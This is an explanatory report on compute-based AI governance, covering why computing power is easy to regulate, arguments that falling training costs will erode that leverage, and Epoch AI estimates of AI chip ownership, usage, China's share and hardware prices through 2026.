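# Compute-based AI governance: how long concentrated computing power can support oversight of AI

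## What compute is and why AI oversight came to rest on it

"Compute" is the computing power that developers use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. In compute-based governance, a government oversees the companies that build these models by tracking, rationing or attaching conditions to large amounts of computing power. The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" if its training used more than a set amount of compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), a report by nineteen researchers from universities, research institutes and OpenAI, makes the fullest case for the approach.

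Such rules are suited to conditions where the most capable models cost so much to train that only a few companies can build them. A regulator can then oversee every model of that class by supervising those few companies. But a dollar buys more computing power each year, and researchers keep finding ways to train an equally good model with fewer calculations, so more organisations can build a model of any given ability over time. How long compute-based oversight can survive that growth depends partly on the technology and partly on what regulators want oversight to achieve.

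### Chips, data centres, training and inference

Most current AI models are neural networks. A neural network consists of a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, and a scheme for combining them with an input to produce an output. Training sets these numbers. The developer's software feeds the network examples (for a language model, trillions of words of text), compares each output with the right answer, adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeats. Developers call this long first stage pretraining. Shorter stages then make the model more useful, for example by training it further on human judgements of its answers. Inference means running the finished model, such as when the network computes a reply to a question.

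Both activities require enormous amounts of simple arithmetic. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Researchers add up all the operations in a training run to get its training compute, and they rate a chip by the number it can perform each second (FLOP/s). Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, has a rated peak of about 990 trillion operations per second. Running nonstop at that peak, a single H100 would need about 3,200 years to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP (a 1 followed by 26 zeros).

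Developers therefore divide the work among many chips. Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), originally designed for drawing images, which perform many small calculations at the same time. AI Now Institute's 2023 primer *What is "compute", and why does it matter?* estimated that the best AI chips were 10 to 1,000 times as cost-effective as the best general-purpose processors. It also estimated that training a large model on AI chips of an older manufacturing generation would cost at least 33 times as much. That difference in cost explains why developers wait for the newest chips instead of using the ones they have.

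The chips sit in data centres, industrial buildings with heavy power supplies and cooling, where fast links join tens of thousands of chips into one system. Because chips differ by maker and model, analysts measure a site in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing power. The largest site in *Data centers*, a directory from the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI, is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's profile of the site, *Colossus 2*, estimates that it has 946 megawatts of computing equipment and a capital cost of $35.8 billion.

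A developer trains a model once, but the model runs inference every time it answers a question. One reply costs very little, but hundreds of millions of replies can cost more than the training did, and Amazon's cloud division once estimated that inference made up 90 percent of its AI workload. For oversight, the difference in minimum scale matters more than these totals. Training a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) takes thousands of chips working together. Running one copy takes perhaps a few dozen, according to Sastry and colleagues (2024), and anyone who has the model file can copy it.

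### Why capability has followed training compute

Developers pay for large training runs because the results have been predictable. Researchers have found that a model's error on its training task falls along a smooth curve as its size, data and training compute grow together, a pattern known as scaling laws. A language model's training task is to predict the next word or piece of a word, and its error measure, cross-entropy loss, is lower the more probability the model gave to what came next. The curve follows a power law, so each tenfold increase in compute removes roughly the same fraction of the error that can still be removed. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) explains that adding compute without adding data soon brings diminishing returns. Scaling laws can also be used to predict the loss more reliably than any one skill. Performance on a single task can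 jump without warning, though some researchers attribute part of the suddenness to tests that give no credit for almost correct answers.

This predictability led to an enormous rise in spending. Between 2010 and 2023, the compute behind notable models grew about 350 million times, doubling roughly every six months, while the number of operations a dollar buys doubled only every two to two and a half years. Cheaper hardware would account for a factor of roughly 40 to 90 over that period. The rest, a factor of several million, had to come from larger budgets. Epoch AI finds that since 2020 the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year and the cost of training them has grown 3.5-fold a year. The largest known run, for Grok 4, took about 5×10^26 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate, five times the example run.

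### Four properties that make compute governable

Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is easier to regulate than the other ingredients of AI (data, algorithms and skilled people) because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and has a concentrated supply chain.

Large clusters of chips are hard to hide. In 2023, Amazon's cloud division announced a cluster of 20,000 H100s. The published power rating of 10.2 kilowatts for every eight chips implied that it would draw more than 25 megawatts, before cooling and networking. Outsiders now routinely estimate the size of far bigger sites. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how staff find candidate sites through company announcements, news and satellite images, study the imagery together with permits and disclosures, and use models to estimate each site's power, compute and cost. The method also works in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*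 estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, some 7 percent of Colossus 2, based partly on satellite images and a model of how much power its cooling equipment can support.

Public listings and satellite images of data centres leave gaps. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that the listings vary in completeness and accuracy. An operator could also build underground or inside another industrial complex. Even when a data centre is visible, an image doesn't show what its chips are computing, and only the owner or the customer can report that.

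Compute is excludable because chips are physical objects. Anyone who wants to use a chip must own or rent it, its holder can disconnect users, and capacity that one customer is using is unavailable to others. Sastry and colleagues contrast this with the American government's attempt in the 1970s to restrict the encryption method RSA, which failed because anyone could copy the published algorithm. A weakness of exclusion is that it gives those excluded a reason to make their own chips; the Horinger centre, for example, runs on Huawei's Ascend chips.

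Measuring a cluster's capacity takes little more than multiplying the number of chips by the peak speed of each. Twenty thousand H100s, at 990 trillion operations per second each, have a combined peak of about 2×10^19. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies to report clusters above 10^20 operations per second, or roughly 100,000 H100s. Talent can't be calculated in a comparable way. Citation counts are about the best measure available, and they favour older researchers and some fields over others. The compute used in a particular training run is harder to measure than a cluster's capacity, because methods for calculating it are not yet fully standard.

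A few firms dominate several steps of the AI chip supply chain. Nvidia had over 90 percent of the market for data-centre GPU designs when Sastry and colleagues wrote. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, had about 90 percent of contract production of advanced chips in 2020. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that TSMC needs to print the finest circuit patterns. Newcomers cannot enter quickly because those machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop. Data-centre AI chips also made up under 1 percent of advanced chips in 2022 and about one in 400,000 of all chips, so a government could watch them closely and leave phones, laptops and game consoles alone.

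Sastry and colleagues grade the inputs to AI, and the trained model that results, on all four properties:

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

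These grades are the authors' judgements and aren't based on a defined scale. Still, much of their case for regulating development as well as use rests on the contrast between compute and the trained model. In most industries, the law punishes harmful uses of a product once it exists. With a trained model that may be too late, because copies run on modest hardware in unknown locations, and thieves can take a model that its developer never released. A single use can also do disproportionate harm, because a pathogen design can spread without the model that produced it. The authors therefore prefer to intervene during development, while the model still needs a large data centre.

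### Knowing, steering and enforcing

Sastry and colleagues see three things that governments could do with this leverage, which they call visibility, allocation and enforcement.

Visibility means knowing who is building what. Before 2023 the American government typically learned of a new frontier model when the public did. Executive Order 14110 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations to the government and share the results of safety tests. Cloud companies, which rent out most of the chips that AI developers use, could check the identity of large customers and report heavy use, much as banks do, without reading anyone's data. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* points out that these companies already see how many chips a customer uses, of what type and for how long. It adds that network traffic hints at what the chips are being used for, because a cluster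 serving users constantly exchanges data with the internet, whereas one training a model mostly reads from local storage.

Allocation means influencing who gets resources. Governments already do this when they subsidise compute for universities. AI Now reported in 2023 that the largest university model had used 1 percent as much compute as the largest industry model. Governments could also subsidise compute for defensive or medical research. A more ambitious idea is a public reserve of compute, which a government or an alliance would release or hold back to influence the pace of AI progress.

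The simplest way to enforce the rules is to cut off a violator's access to computing power. Other tools would build the rules into the hardware. A manufacturer could sell chips that form fast connections with only a few other chips, which would be enough for modest work but useless for a frontier training run. No such chip existed in 2024. More speculatively, several parties could hold cryptographic keys to a large training run, so that it starts only if enough of them agree, an arrangement comparable to the locks on nuclear weapons.

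The proposals differ widely in readiness. Reporting needs a law and some paperwork, while the hardware locks need years of research. Sastry and colleagues disagree among themselves about which proposals are desirable, and warn that careless versions would expose private information and concentrate power. Heim and colleagues caution that several of the report's authors worked at OpenAI, which has an interest in how governments regulate its field, and they call suspicion about this healthy.

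Legislators took up the easiest part of this programme, a compute threshold that determines who owes duties to the regulator. Caputo attributes this to training scale, which let officials track the scarce inputs, predict roughly what a larger run would produce, and place the burden on big companies that could bear it rather than on users. In Europe, Caputo expects the threshold to matter more than its legal status as a presumption suggests. The other routes to classifying a model require officials to know already which models to examine. In practice, they know because there are only a few leading companies.

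### The argument that the barrier will fall

There is a simple objection to this reliance on a few companies. It concerns "guardrails", the measures that keep a powerful model from doing harm: testing it before release, training it to refuse dangerous requests, limiting who may use it, and monitoring those who do.

1. The few developers who can afford frontier training are the ones who apply guardrails to the most capable models.
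2. Their guardrails bind the world only while nobody else can afford to train a model with the same capabilities.
3. The cost of training a model with any given capabilities is falling.
4. So the guardrails rest on a barrier of capital, and that barrier will not last.

In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) argued early on against a proposal to let only licensed companies build state-of-the-art models. Licensing "would, at most, buy a few years of time", they wrote, after which too many actors could pay for training for anyone to police them. They pointed out that training an image classifier to a fixed standard became 44 times cheaper between 2012 and 2019. That is equivalent to the cost halving about every 15 months. They also cited Falcon, then among the best open language models, which was trained on 384 Nvidia A100 chips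 for 60 days at a cost they estimated at under $1 million. At the hourly cloud prices they quote, the cost comes to between $0.8 million and $2.3 million, so their estimate assumes a price near the bottom of that range or a bulk discount. Many thousands of organisations could have paid even the higher figure. But Falcon was well short of the frontier of its day, so its price shows how cheap a good model had become, but not how soon others could afford the best one.

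Supporters of compute governance accept the trend. GovAI's *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities* reports that training a classifier to 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. That is a much steeper fall than 44-fold in seven years, because the rate depends on the task and on what one counts. Sastry and colleagues concede that the compute governance they propose is affected too, with compute becoming "somewhat less governable" every year. Training to a given level takes fewer operations each year, each operation costs less, and better methods of splitting a run across several sites may remove the need for one conspicuous building.

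The most detailed version is Choussat (2025), *How powerful AI gets cheap*, which returns to the history of encryption. Sastry and colleagues use RSA to show that governments cannot keep control of an algorithm, while Choussat looks at the years after its release. RSA was public from the late 1970s, but consumers did not have computers powerful enough to run it until the early 1990s. The price of hardware had been the real barrier, and once it fell, two decades of official resistance to private encryption collapsed. Choussat expects the same of AI and tentatively forecasts that by the early 2030s a leading company could afford to train a model capable of giving expert scientific advice, including to someone making a biological weapon. By the end of that decade, training one would cost single-digit millions of dollars. The forecast starts from an estimate that training would take 10^35 FLOP,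 which Choussat regards as an upper bound. A lower requirement would bring both dates forward. The forecast also assumes that efficiency keeps improving at roughly its past pace for years, and a slowdown would delay both dates.

Newcomers lack more than money, and the argument needs the other obstacles to be weak. *Is the cat out of the bag?*, an essay on who could build advanced AI, holds that they are, because techniques tend to be simple once discovered and the knowledge spreads fast. Choussat is less sure about the speed, because leading companies have largely stopped publishing their methods, which delays imitators until they work out equivalents. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) takes the spread as given and asks governments to look beyond large-scale compute to algorithms, data and decentralised computing power.

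### Which premises are facts and which are choices

Nobody in this debate disputes that the cost is falling, but people disagree about how fast, and about which cost is meant. Training frontier models gets more expensive every year, as Epoch AI's figures show, while the price of matching an existing model falls. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, by Pilz, Heim and Brown, distinguishes two effects of improving efficiency. The access effect is that more actors can afford a given capability. The performance effect is that any given budget, including the largest, buys more capability. Leaders may therefore stay ahead even as many others become able to reproduce the models those leaders built two years earlier. GovAI uses the term "critical period" for the time between a leader first reaching a capability and many others being able to reproduce it, and expects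 this period to be short.

Sastry and colleagues say that the damage to compute governance depends on whether relative or absolute capability matters more. If being ahead is what matters, as in military competition or in attack and defence on computer networks, a regulator who always covers the current leaders may be covering the right people. If some fixed level of ability is enough for catastrophe, it is still enough when the thousandth actor reaches it, however far ahead the leaders have moved. Evidence about particular risks can help determine which kind of capability matters more, but trends in chips or algorithms cannot.

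A few developers apply the guardrails partly because of who owns the chips and partly because of policy. Epoch AI estimates that five companies held about 71 percent of global AI compute at the end of 2025. Legislators chose to place duties on those who train models. They could also place duties on cloud companies, chip sellers or businesses that deploy models, and some of those duties would still apply after new developers arrived.

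The claim that guardrails bind only while nobody else can afford the training mixes the two in another way. It is nearly true by definition of voluntary measures, because one company's safety policy does not govern its competitor. A law, however, can cover every developer that the state can find and compel to comply, whether there are five or fifty. Enforcement becomes more expensive and intrusive as the number of developers grows, and Narayanan and Kapoor's real claim is that the surveillance and international cooperation required would become unacceptable, which is a political judgement about what societies will tolerate. Guardrails can also fail while nobody else can afford the training, if a leading developer publishes a model's parameters or has them stolen.

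All four steps assume that training compute still determines what a model can do. Caputo questioned this in January 2025, when reports suggested that larger pretraining runs were yielding smaller gains and companies were turning to "reasoning" models, which use more inference compute for each answer. If capability comes increasingly from sources other than training compute, a rule tied to it could miss dangerous models even if only the leading developers could still carry out frontier training. Frontier training compute has kept rising since then, so those developers evidently still find it worth buying, but this doesn't show how well a regulator can judge a model's abilities from the compute used to train it.

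The conclusion that the barrier "will not last" also raises the policy question of how long it needs to last. A few years would do little to justify a licensing system meant to keep dangerous models out of most hands permanently, but could be very useful to a government that needed the time to secure its computer networks or improve its screening of synthetic DNA orders.

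## Measuring how concentrated AI compute is

Five companies owned about 71 percent of global AI compute at the end of 2025. Other companies manufactured the chips, and companies other than the owners used many of them. Concentration is highest among manufacturers, lower among owners, and lowest among the developers who train and run models. A regulator has different powers over each group, so the claim that "a few companies control AI compute" needs to specify which companies and what kind of control.

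### Chip makers and their suppliers

TSMC makes nearly all of the world's leading AI chips, but chip design is less concentrated. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, Nvidia accounted for about half of the AI chips shipped by late 2025 and over 66 percent of their computing capacity. Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share at over 90 percent, but they counted only GPUs. That excludes the tensor processing units (TPUs) that Google, the second-largest designer by volume, designs mostly for its own data centres. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom, which supplies the TPUs, shipped about 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026, with a combined capacity of 2 million H100-equivalents, double the previous quarter's.

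Some other parts of the chip supply chain are nearly as concentrated as TSMC's. Three companies (Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron) make most of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and joining this memory to the processor requires a special packaging process. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest AI chip designers outside China used over 90 percent of the world's supply of both this memory and this packaging, but only about 12 percent of its advanced processor production. A government tracking AI chip production could therefore learn more from memory and packaging orders than from processor orders, since most of those processors go into other products.

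Governments can require chip makers to obtain export licences, report their sales or build limits into the hardware. These measures apply to very few companies, and they take effect before anyone has the chips. But they do not affect chips already sold, and manufacturers do not know what customers will use the chips to compute. They also work only if the countries where the makers are based cooperate. Huawei, which American controls cut off from TSMC, built a separate manufacturing chain and supplied roughly 6 percent of AI chips in 2025.

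### Owners of chips

The five largest owners of AI compute are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, which the industry calls "hyperscalers" because of the size of their data centres. Epoch AI estimates that their combined share of the world's total rose from 63 percent in the first quarter of 2024 to 71 percent in the last quarter of 2025. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google alone held around 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world's total of about 20 million. CoreWeave is far behind the five, with about 850,000. It is the largest of the "neoclouds", newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips.

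All five except Meta are major cloud companies, so a regulator can require them to identify large customers and cut off violators, which a chip maker cannot do after a sale. But a rule that covers only rented chips would miss developers that train on their own chips, such as Google and Meta.

Companies rarely disclose how many AI chips they buy, so Epoch AI infers who owns them. It first estimates each chip designer's sales from revenue, prices and company statements. It then converts the chips to H100-equivalents by comparing peak speeds in 8-bit arithmetic, a fast, low-precision format that developers now use widely. Finally, it assigns the chips to owners, which is simple for Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips because both companies kept their own chips through 2025.

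Nvidia's sales are harder to divide by customer. Nvidia has said several times that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue. Financial analysts estimate that in 2024 Microsoft accounted for about 21 percent of data-centre revenue, Meta for 11 percent, and Amazon and Google for 8 percent each. Epoch AI compares these shares with each company's capital spending. It raised Meta's share to about 13 percent for 2025, because an unchanged share would have meant that Meta was spending a smaller part of its budget on Nvidia chips while rapidly expanding its data centres.

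A further correction is needed because the biggest customers pay less per chip, which makes their share of chips slightly larger than their share of revenue. If they make up a fraction *h* of the market and get a discount *d*, each dollar they spend buys (1 − *hd*)/(1 − *d*) times as many chips as it would at the average price. With *h* at one half and *d* between 5 and 10 percent, this factor is 1.03 to 1.06.

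The results are rough. Most of the sales estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* have a 90 percent range that spans a factor of about two, and Epoch AI is least sure of its estimates for Amazon's chips. The data cover five designers, so they leave out Meta's hundreds of thousands of installed custom chips. They also count chips that have not yet been switched on and old chips that have been retired. A chip's peak speed on paper is also an imperfect guide to how fast it does real work.

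Some of the rise from 63 to 71 percent may come from gaps in the data. Epoch AI's records start in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for the other designers, so they omit the older TPUs that Google already owned. This lowers the five companies' share more in early 2024, when the world's stock was small, than at the end of 2025. The share may not keep rising. Nvidia reported that customers other than the hyperscalers led its growth in the quarter that ended in January 2026.

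The biggest gap for a regulator is in information about the smaller owners, which outsiders know least about. Roughly a quarter of the computing capacity of Nvidia's chips belongs to companies that Epoch AI cannot list in full. Dozens of neoclouds may own most of this share. Other owners are businesses with their own uses for AI, such as Tesla, which disclosed 120,000 H100-equivalents of training capacity in September 2025. A new developer might well find its first large cluster among these smaller owners.

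### Users of chips

OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the chips they use. At the end of 2025, OpenAI rented mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. A list of chip owners therefore omits two of the developers that regulators of frontier models would most want to cover. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers were using in December 2025 for research, training and inference combined. The evidence for each estimate is in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

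| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90 percent range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | OpenAI's statement that it had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | Google's chips, and a judgement of DeepMind's share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | An OpenAI memo that put Anthropic at 1.4 gigawatts |
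| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | Meta's chips, and a judgement of the lab's share |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | Company statements about its two Colossus data centres |

The quality of this evidence varies. Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's chip count from electrical power, using Nvidia's sales mix for each year and each server type's power draw. A separate calculation based on OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion gives 1.64 million, very close to the first result. The figure for Anthropic relies on a competitor's memo to investors, and Anthropic's reported cloud bill, 42 percent of OpenAI's, would suggest a smaller fleet.

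The estimate for DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, starts from the roughly 3.4 million H100-equivalents that Google had in operation. Google has said that about half of its AI compute serves its cloud business. Epoch AI's central guess is that DeepMind's models and research use 35 percent of that half and 57 percent of the rest, or 46 percent overall. It considers anything from a third to two-thirds plausible. The estimate for Meta also relies on a guess, because Meta doesn't publish how it divides its chips between its frontier laboratory and the systems that choose posts and advertisements.

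The developer is the natural party to hold responsible for the model itself, because it knows what a training run is for and can test the model, secure its files and decide whether to release it. A regulator can make all of these steps compulsory. But anyone who can rent enough chips can become a developer, so there may always be new companies to supervise.

People often confuse the owners of AI chips with their users. Crediting DeepMind with all of Google's chips overstates its compute about threefold, and adding Anthropic's 1.2 million H100-equivalents to the holdings of Amazon and Google counts the same chips twice. Who uses an owner's chips can also change within months. In May 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 280,000 H100-equivalents, to Anthropic, a competitor. Epoch AI's list of record-setting data centres now shows Anthropic as the site's user even in the entry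 for September 2024, when xAI was training its own models there. Anthropic is also becoming an owner, having ordered $21 billion worth of TPUs.

### Why the leading developers use a minority of the total

The five medians add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 31 percent of the 20 million that chip companies had sold by the end of 2025. Some of those chips had not yet been installed. If installation takes three months, about 16 million were running and the five developers used 38 percent of them. If it takes six months, about 12 million were running and the share is close to half. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) also concludes that the five probably had less than half.

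Much of the rest goes to services that people don't usually think of as frontier AI. Google and Meta use large numbers of chips to recommend content and place advertisements, which bring in most of their revenue. Cloud customers include smaller developers of language models, companies that run open-weight models (which anyone can download), and researchers in fields such as biology and robotics. The table also leaves out the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers. Including them might raise OpenAI's total by up to a quarter.

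The leading developers' share of the world's compute may grow quickly. OpenAI roughly quadrupled its compute in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock about tripled in 2025. In a deliberately simple illustration from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20 percent of the world's compute, and their compute and the world's stock keep growing at those rates. Their share then grows by a third each year, doubling in two and a half years and passing 80 percent within five. More recent spending fits the first part of this path. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure between July and September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, and its compute spending is growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI.

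The later years of the illustration are much less certain. Once a few developers use most of the world's chips, they can expand only as fast as the chip industry does. For their compute to keep quadrupling, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks that would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

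### China's share

Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's count of official sales and Huawei's chips. That count excludes chips smuggled into China despite American export controls, which Epoch AI estimates at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents. The median estimate, 660,000, is about a third of all the compute in China, and adding it raises China's share to between 8 and 9 percent. Neither share includes chips in other countries that Chinese companies rent through the cloud, a practice Epoch AI notes is generally legal under the American rules.

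A newer estimate from October 2026, in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, uses customs records to trace where chips went. It puts 72 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. An earlier Epoch AI study, quoted by Human Progress, gave the United States about 75 percent and China 15 percent. That study counted only the large AI supercomputers in its dataset, so the two results don't show that China's share has fallen. The Federal Reserve (2026), whose staff have used Epoch AI's data on such systems, treats the Chinese totals as a lower bound because so little information about them is public.

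Domestic production is unlikely to raise China's share much in the next few years. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1 percent as much by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips.

### How many chips the example run needs

Five percent sounds negligible, but 5 percent of 20 million is a million H100-equivalents. Whether a holding of that size matters depends on how many chips it takes to train a model of concern. Take a training run of 10^26 FLOP, the level at which Executive Order 14110 required developers to report. The number of chips it needs is the total number of operations divided by what one chip can do in the time available:

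chips = training compute ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × time)

A chip's utilisation is the fraction of its peak speed that it achieves in practice. An H100 has a peak of about 10^15 operations per second. At 40 percent utilisation, it performs about 3.1 × 10^21 operations in 90 days (7.8 million seconds). A training run of about 10^26 operations therefore needs about 32,000 H100s to finish in that time, which is 0.16 percent of the world's stock at the end of 2025. Meta used the same number to train Llama 4 Behemoth, in the largest training run it disclosed in 2025.

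This calculation uses the H100's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic. The chip is about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, so a developer who could do the whole run in 8-bit at the same utilisation would need only about 16,000 H100s.

Dividing various holdings by 32,000 gives the number of example runs that each could support at once:

| Holding | H100-equivalents | Example runs at once |
|---|---|---|
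| World stock, end of 2025 | 20 million | 625 |
| All owners outside the top five | 5.8 million | 180 |
| Chinese companies, without smuggled chips | 1 million | 31 |
| CoreWeave | 850,000 | 27 |
| Tesla, September 2025 | 120,000 | 3.8 |
| Huawei's Horinger data centre | 81,000 | 2.5 |

The top companies can hold a high and rising share of compute while the amount outside them is also large and growing. The world's stock tripled in 2025, which implies that it was about 6.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2024. Companies outside the top five held 37 percent early in 2024, so they owned at most 2.5 million at the end of that year, assuming their share had not risen. A year later they owned 5.8 million, although their share had fallen to 29 percent. In Epoch AI's illustration of OpenAI and Anthropic reaching 80 percent, the compute used by everyone else still grows almost fiftyfold in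 five years, because the total grows so fast.

These totals exaggerate how easily a newcomer could start, because most of the chips outside the top five are busy and many are in clusters too small or too far apart for a large training run. A regulator would learn more from a count of the organisations that own at least 32,000 well-connected chips or could rent that many for three months. Epoch AI's published categories can't be used for that count because they lump most of the smaller owners together. Cloud companies could supply much of it if a government required them to report their largest clusters and customers.

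The count also depends heavily on the size of the training run. Under the same assumptions, a run as large as Grok 4's, at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, would need about 160,000 H100s. Neither Tesla's disclosed capacity nor the Horinger centre would be enough, while CoreWeave could still support five such runs. As long as frontier training compute keeps growing at the fivefold yearly rate that Epoch AI finds, frontier training can remain limited to a few companies even as many more become able to carry out runs of 10^26 FLOP.

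A developer's total compute is also much larger than the compute in its final training runs. OpenAI's 1.7 million H100-equivalents could have supported more than 50 example runs at once, but about half of its compute in 2025 served users. Most of the compute it spent on research and development in 2024 went to experiments rather than the runs that produced finished models. Using total compute as the entry requirement would therefore greatly overstate the barrier to newcomers. However, a newcomer with 32,000 chips would not necessarily get as much from them as a leading developer, because the leader learned to use chips well through its experiments. The newcomer has to repeat some of that work unless it can get the results from publications, former employees of the leading companies or open-weight models.

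## Estimating what hardware a large training run needs and what it costs

The example run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 32,000 H100s for 90 days. How many organisations could pay for that depends on the price of buying or renting the chips, and on whether the chips must all be in one place, because few sites can hold so many. Chips have become much better value to buy since 2023, but they became more expensive to rent in 2026.

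### Measuring price-performance

Hardware price-performance is the number of operations per second that a buyer gets per dollar spent on chips. Epoch AI estimates that it has grown by about 49 percent a year since 2023, with a 90 percent interval of 36 to 66 percent. At 49 percent, it doubles every 1.7 years. An older Epoch AI estimate of about 37 percent a year implies a doubling every 2.2 years. A fixed amount of computing power would cost about a seventh as much after five years at the newer rate, or about a fifth as much at the older rate.

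The newer estimate covers 24 types of chip. For each quarter, Epoch AI divides the combined performance of all the chips sold by the total that buyers spent on them:

performance per dollar = Σ (performance × units sold) ÷ Σ (price × units sold)

Between the first quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2025, chip performance per dollar rose about 2.5-fold after inflation, or 40 percent a year. A trend line fitted to all twelve quarters gives a higher rate, 49 percent a year, partly because chips were unusually good value in the first quarter. Chips that sell in large numbers affect these figures more than rare ones.

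Price-performance also grew unevenly, rising by only 6 percent a year until mid-2024 and then roughly doubling each year as buyers moved to Blackwell, the Nvidia generation that followed the H100's. A period with only one big change of generation is a weak basis for a forecast. Epoch AI calculated its 90 percent interval by resampling the same twelve quarters, so the interval cannot account for the chance that the next generation arrives late or sells at a higher margin. As a rough independent check, frontier training compute grew fivefold a year while its cost grew 3.5-fold, which implies that developers got about 43 percent more computing per dollar each year.

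Much of the disagreement between estimates comes from which price they use. Epoch AI uses what buyers typically paid, which for an H100 fell from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025. An estimate based on the best value available would use Google's TPU v6e, which offers about two and a half times the performance per dollar of the average purchase. That would understate a newcomer's costs, because Google did not sell the chip, and Epoch AI prices it at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, without the profit margin a newcomer would have had to pay.

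The number format matters too, since Epoch AI notes that developers have been moving to less precise formats, which are faster. To avoid treating a switch in format as an improvement in the chip, Epoch AI multiplies a chip's peak speed by the number of bits in the format. An H100 is twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, so it gets the same score in both. The correction works less well for Nvidia's GB300. In Epoch AI's data, the GB300 offers about a third more performance per dollar than the GB200, the Blackwell chip before it. But according to Nvidia's specifications, the GB300 is about 50 percent faster only in 4-bit arithmetic and no faster in 8-bit or 16-bit. A developer who trains in 8-bit would pay more for a GB300 and get no extra speed.

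All these scores are peak speeds from specification sheets. The share of its peak that a chip reaches depends on its memory, its links to other chips and the software. The prices cover only the chip on its module, not the rest of the server, the network or the building.

The estimates are closer together over a longer period. Epoch AI compares the GB300 with Nvidia's P100 of 2016. After inflation, the GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much and delivers roughly 200 times the performance. That makes it about 37 times as cost-effective, which is again a gain of 49 percent a year over nine years. In 16-bit arithmetic, which both chips support, Nvidia's specifications imply a speed increase of about 120-fold, which lowers the yearly rate to 41 percent. A rate of around 40 percent is therefore easier to defend for a training run than 49 percent.

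### The rise in rental prices in 2026

Epoch AI's series ends in 2025 and uses purchase prices, so it doesn't capture the later rise in rental prices. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers of computing power each month. According to the firm's *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), the hourly price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose 38 percent, from a low of $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026.

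Most of the industry had expected H100 rents to keep falling. One-year contracts had cost roughly $3.05 an hour in the first half of 2023 (the midpoint of the range in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*) and had been falling in price since. Blackwell chips do the same work more cheaply, so their arrival should have lowered rents further. But demand grew faster than the supply of new chips. SemiAnalysis attributes this to wider use of open-weight models, image and video generation, and above all AI agents that work through long tasks in many steps.

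Rising memory prices made the shortage worse. In the first quarter of 2026, contract prices for two common types of server memory were on track to reach about four and five times their level a year earlier. Server makers raised their prices by more than their parts costs had risen. Some cloud operators then delayed or abandoned new clusters because the expected return no longer justified the expense, which kept even more chips off the rental market.

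By March, short-term H100 capacity was sold out. SemiAnalysis found it hard to rent even 64 H100s or H200s, and half the providers it asked had none. Yet its composite price index, which draws heavily on the prices of large cloud companies, barely moved, from $2.84 in October to $2.80 in March. Providers of short-term capacity seldom change their posted prices, so a shortage affects availability first and can be missed by anyone who follows only those prices.

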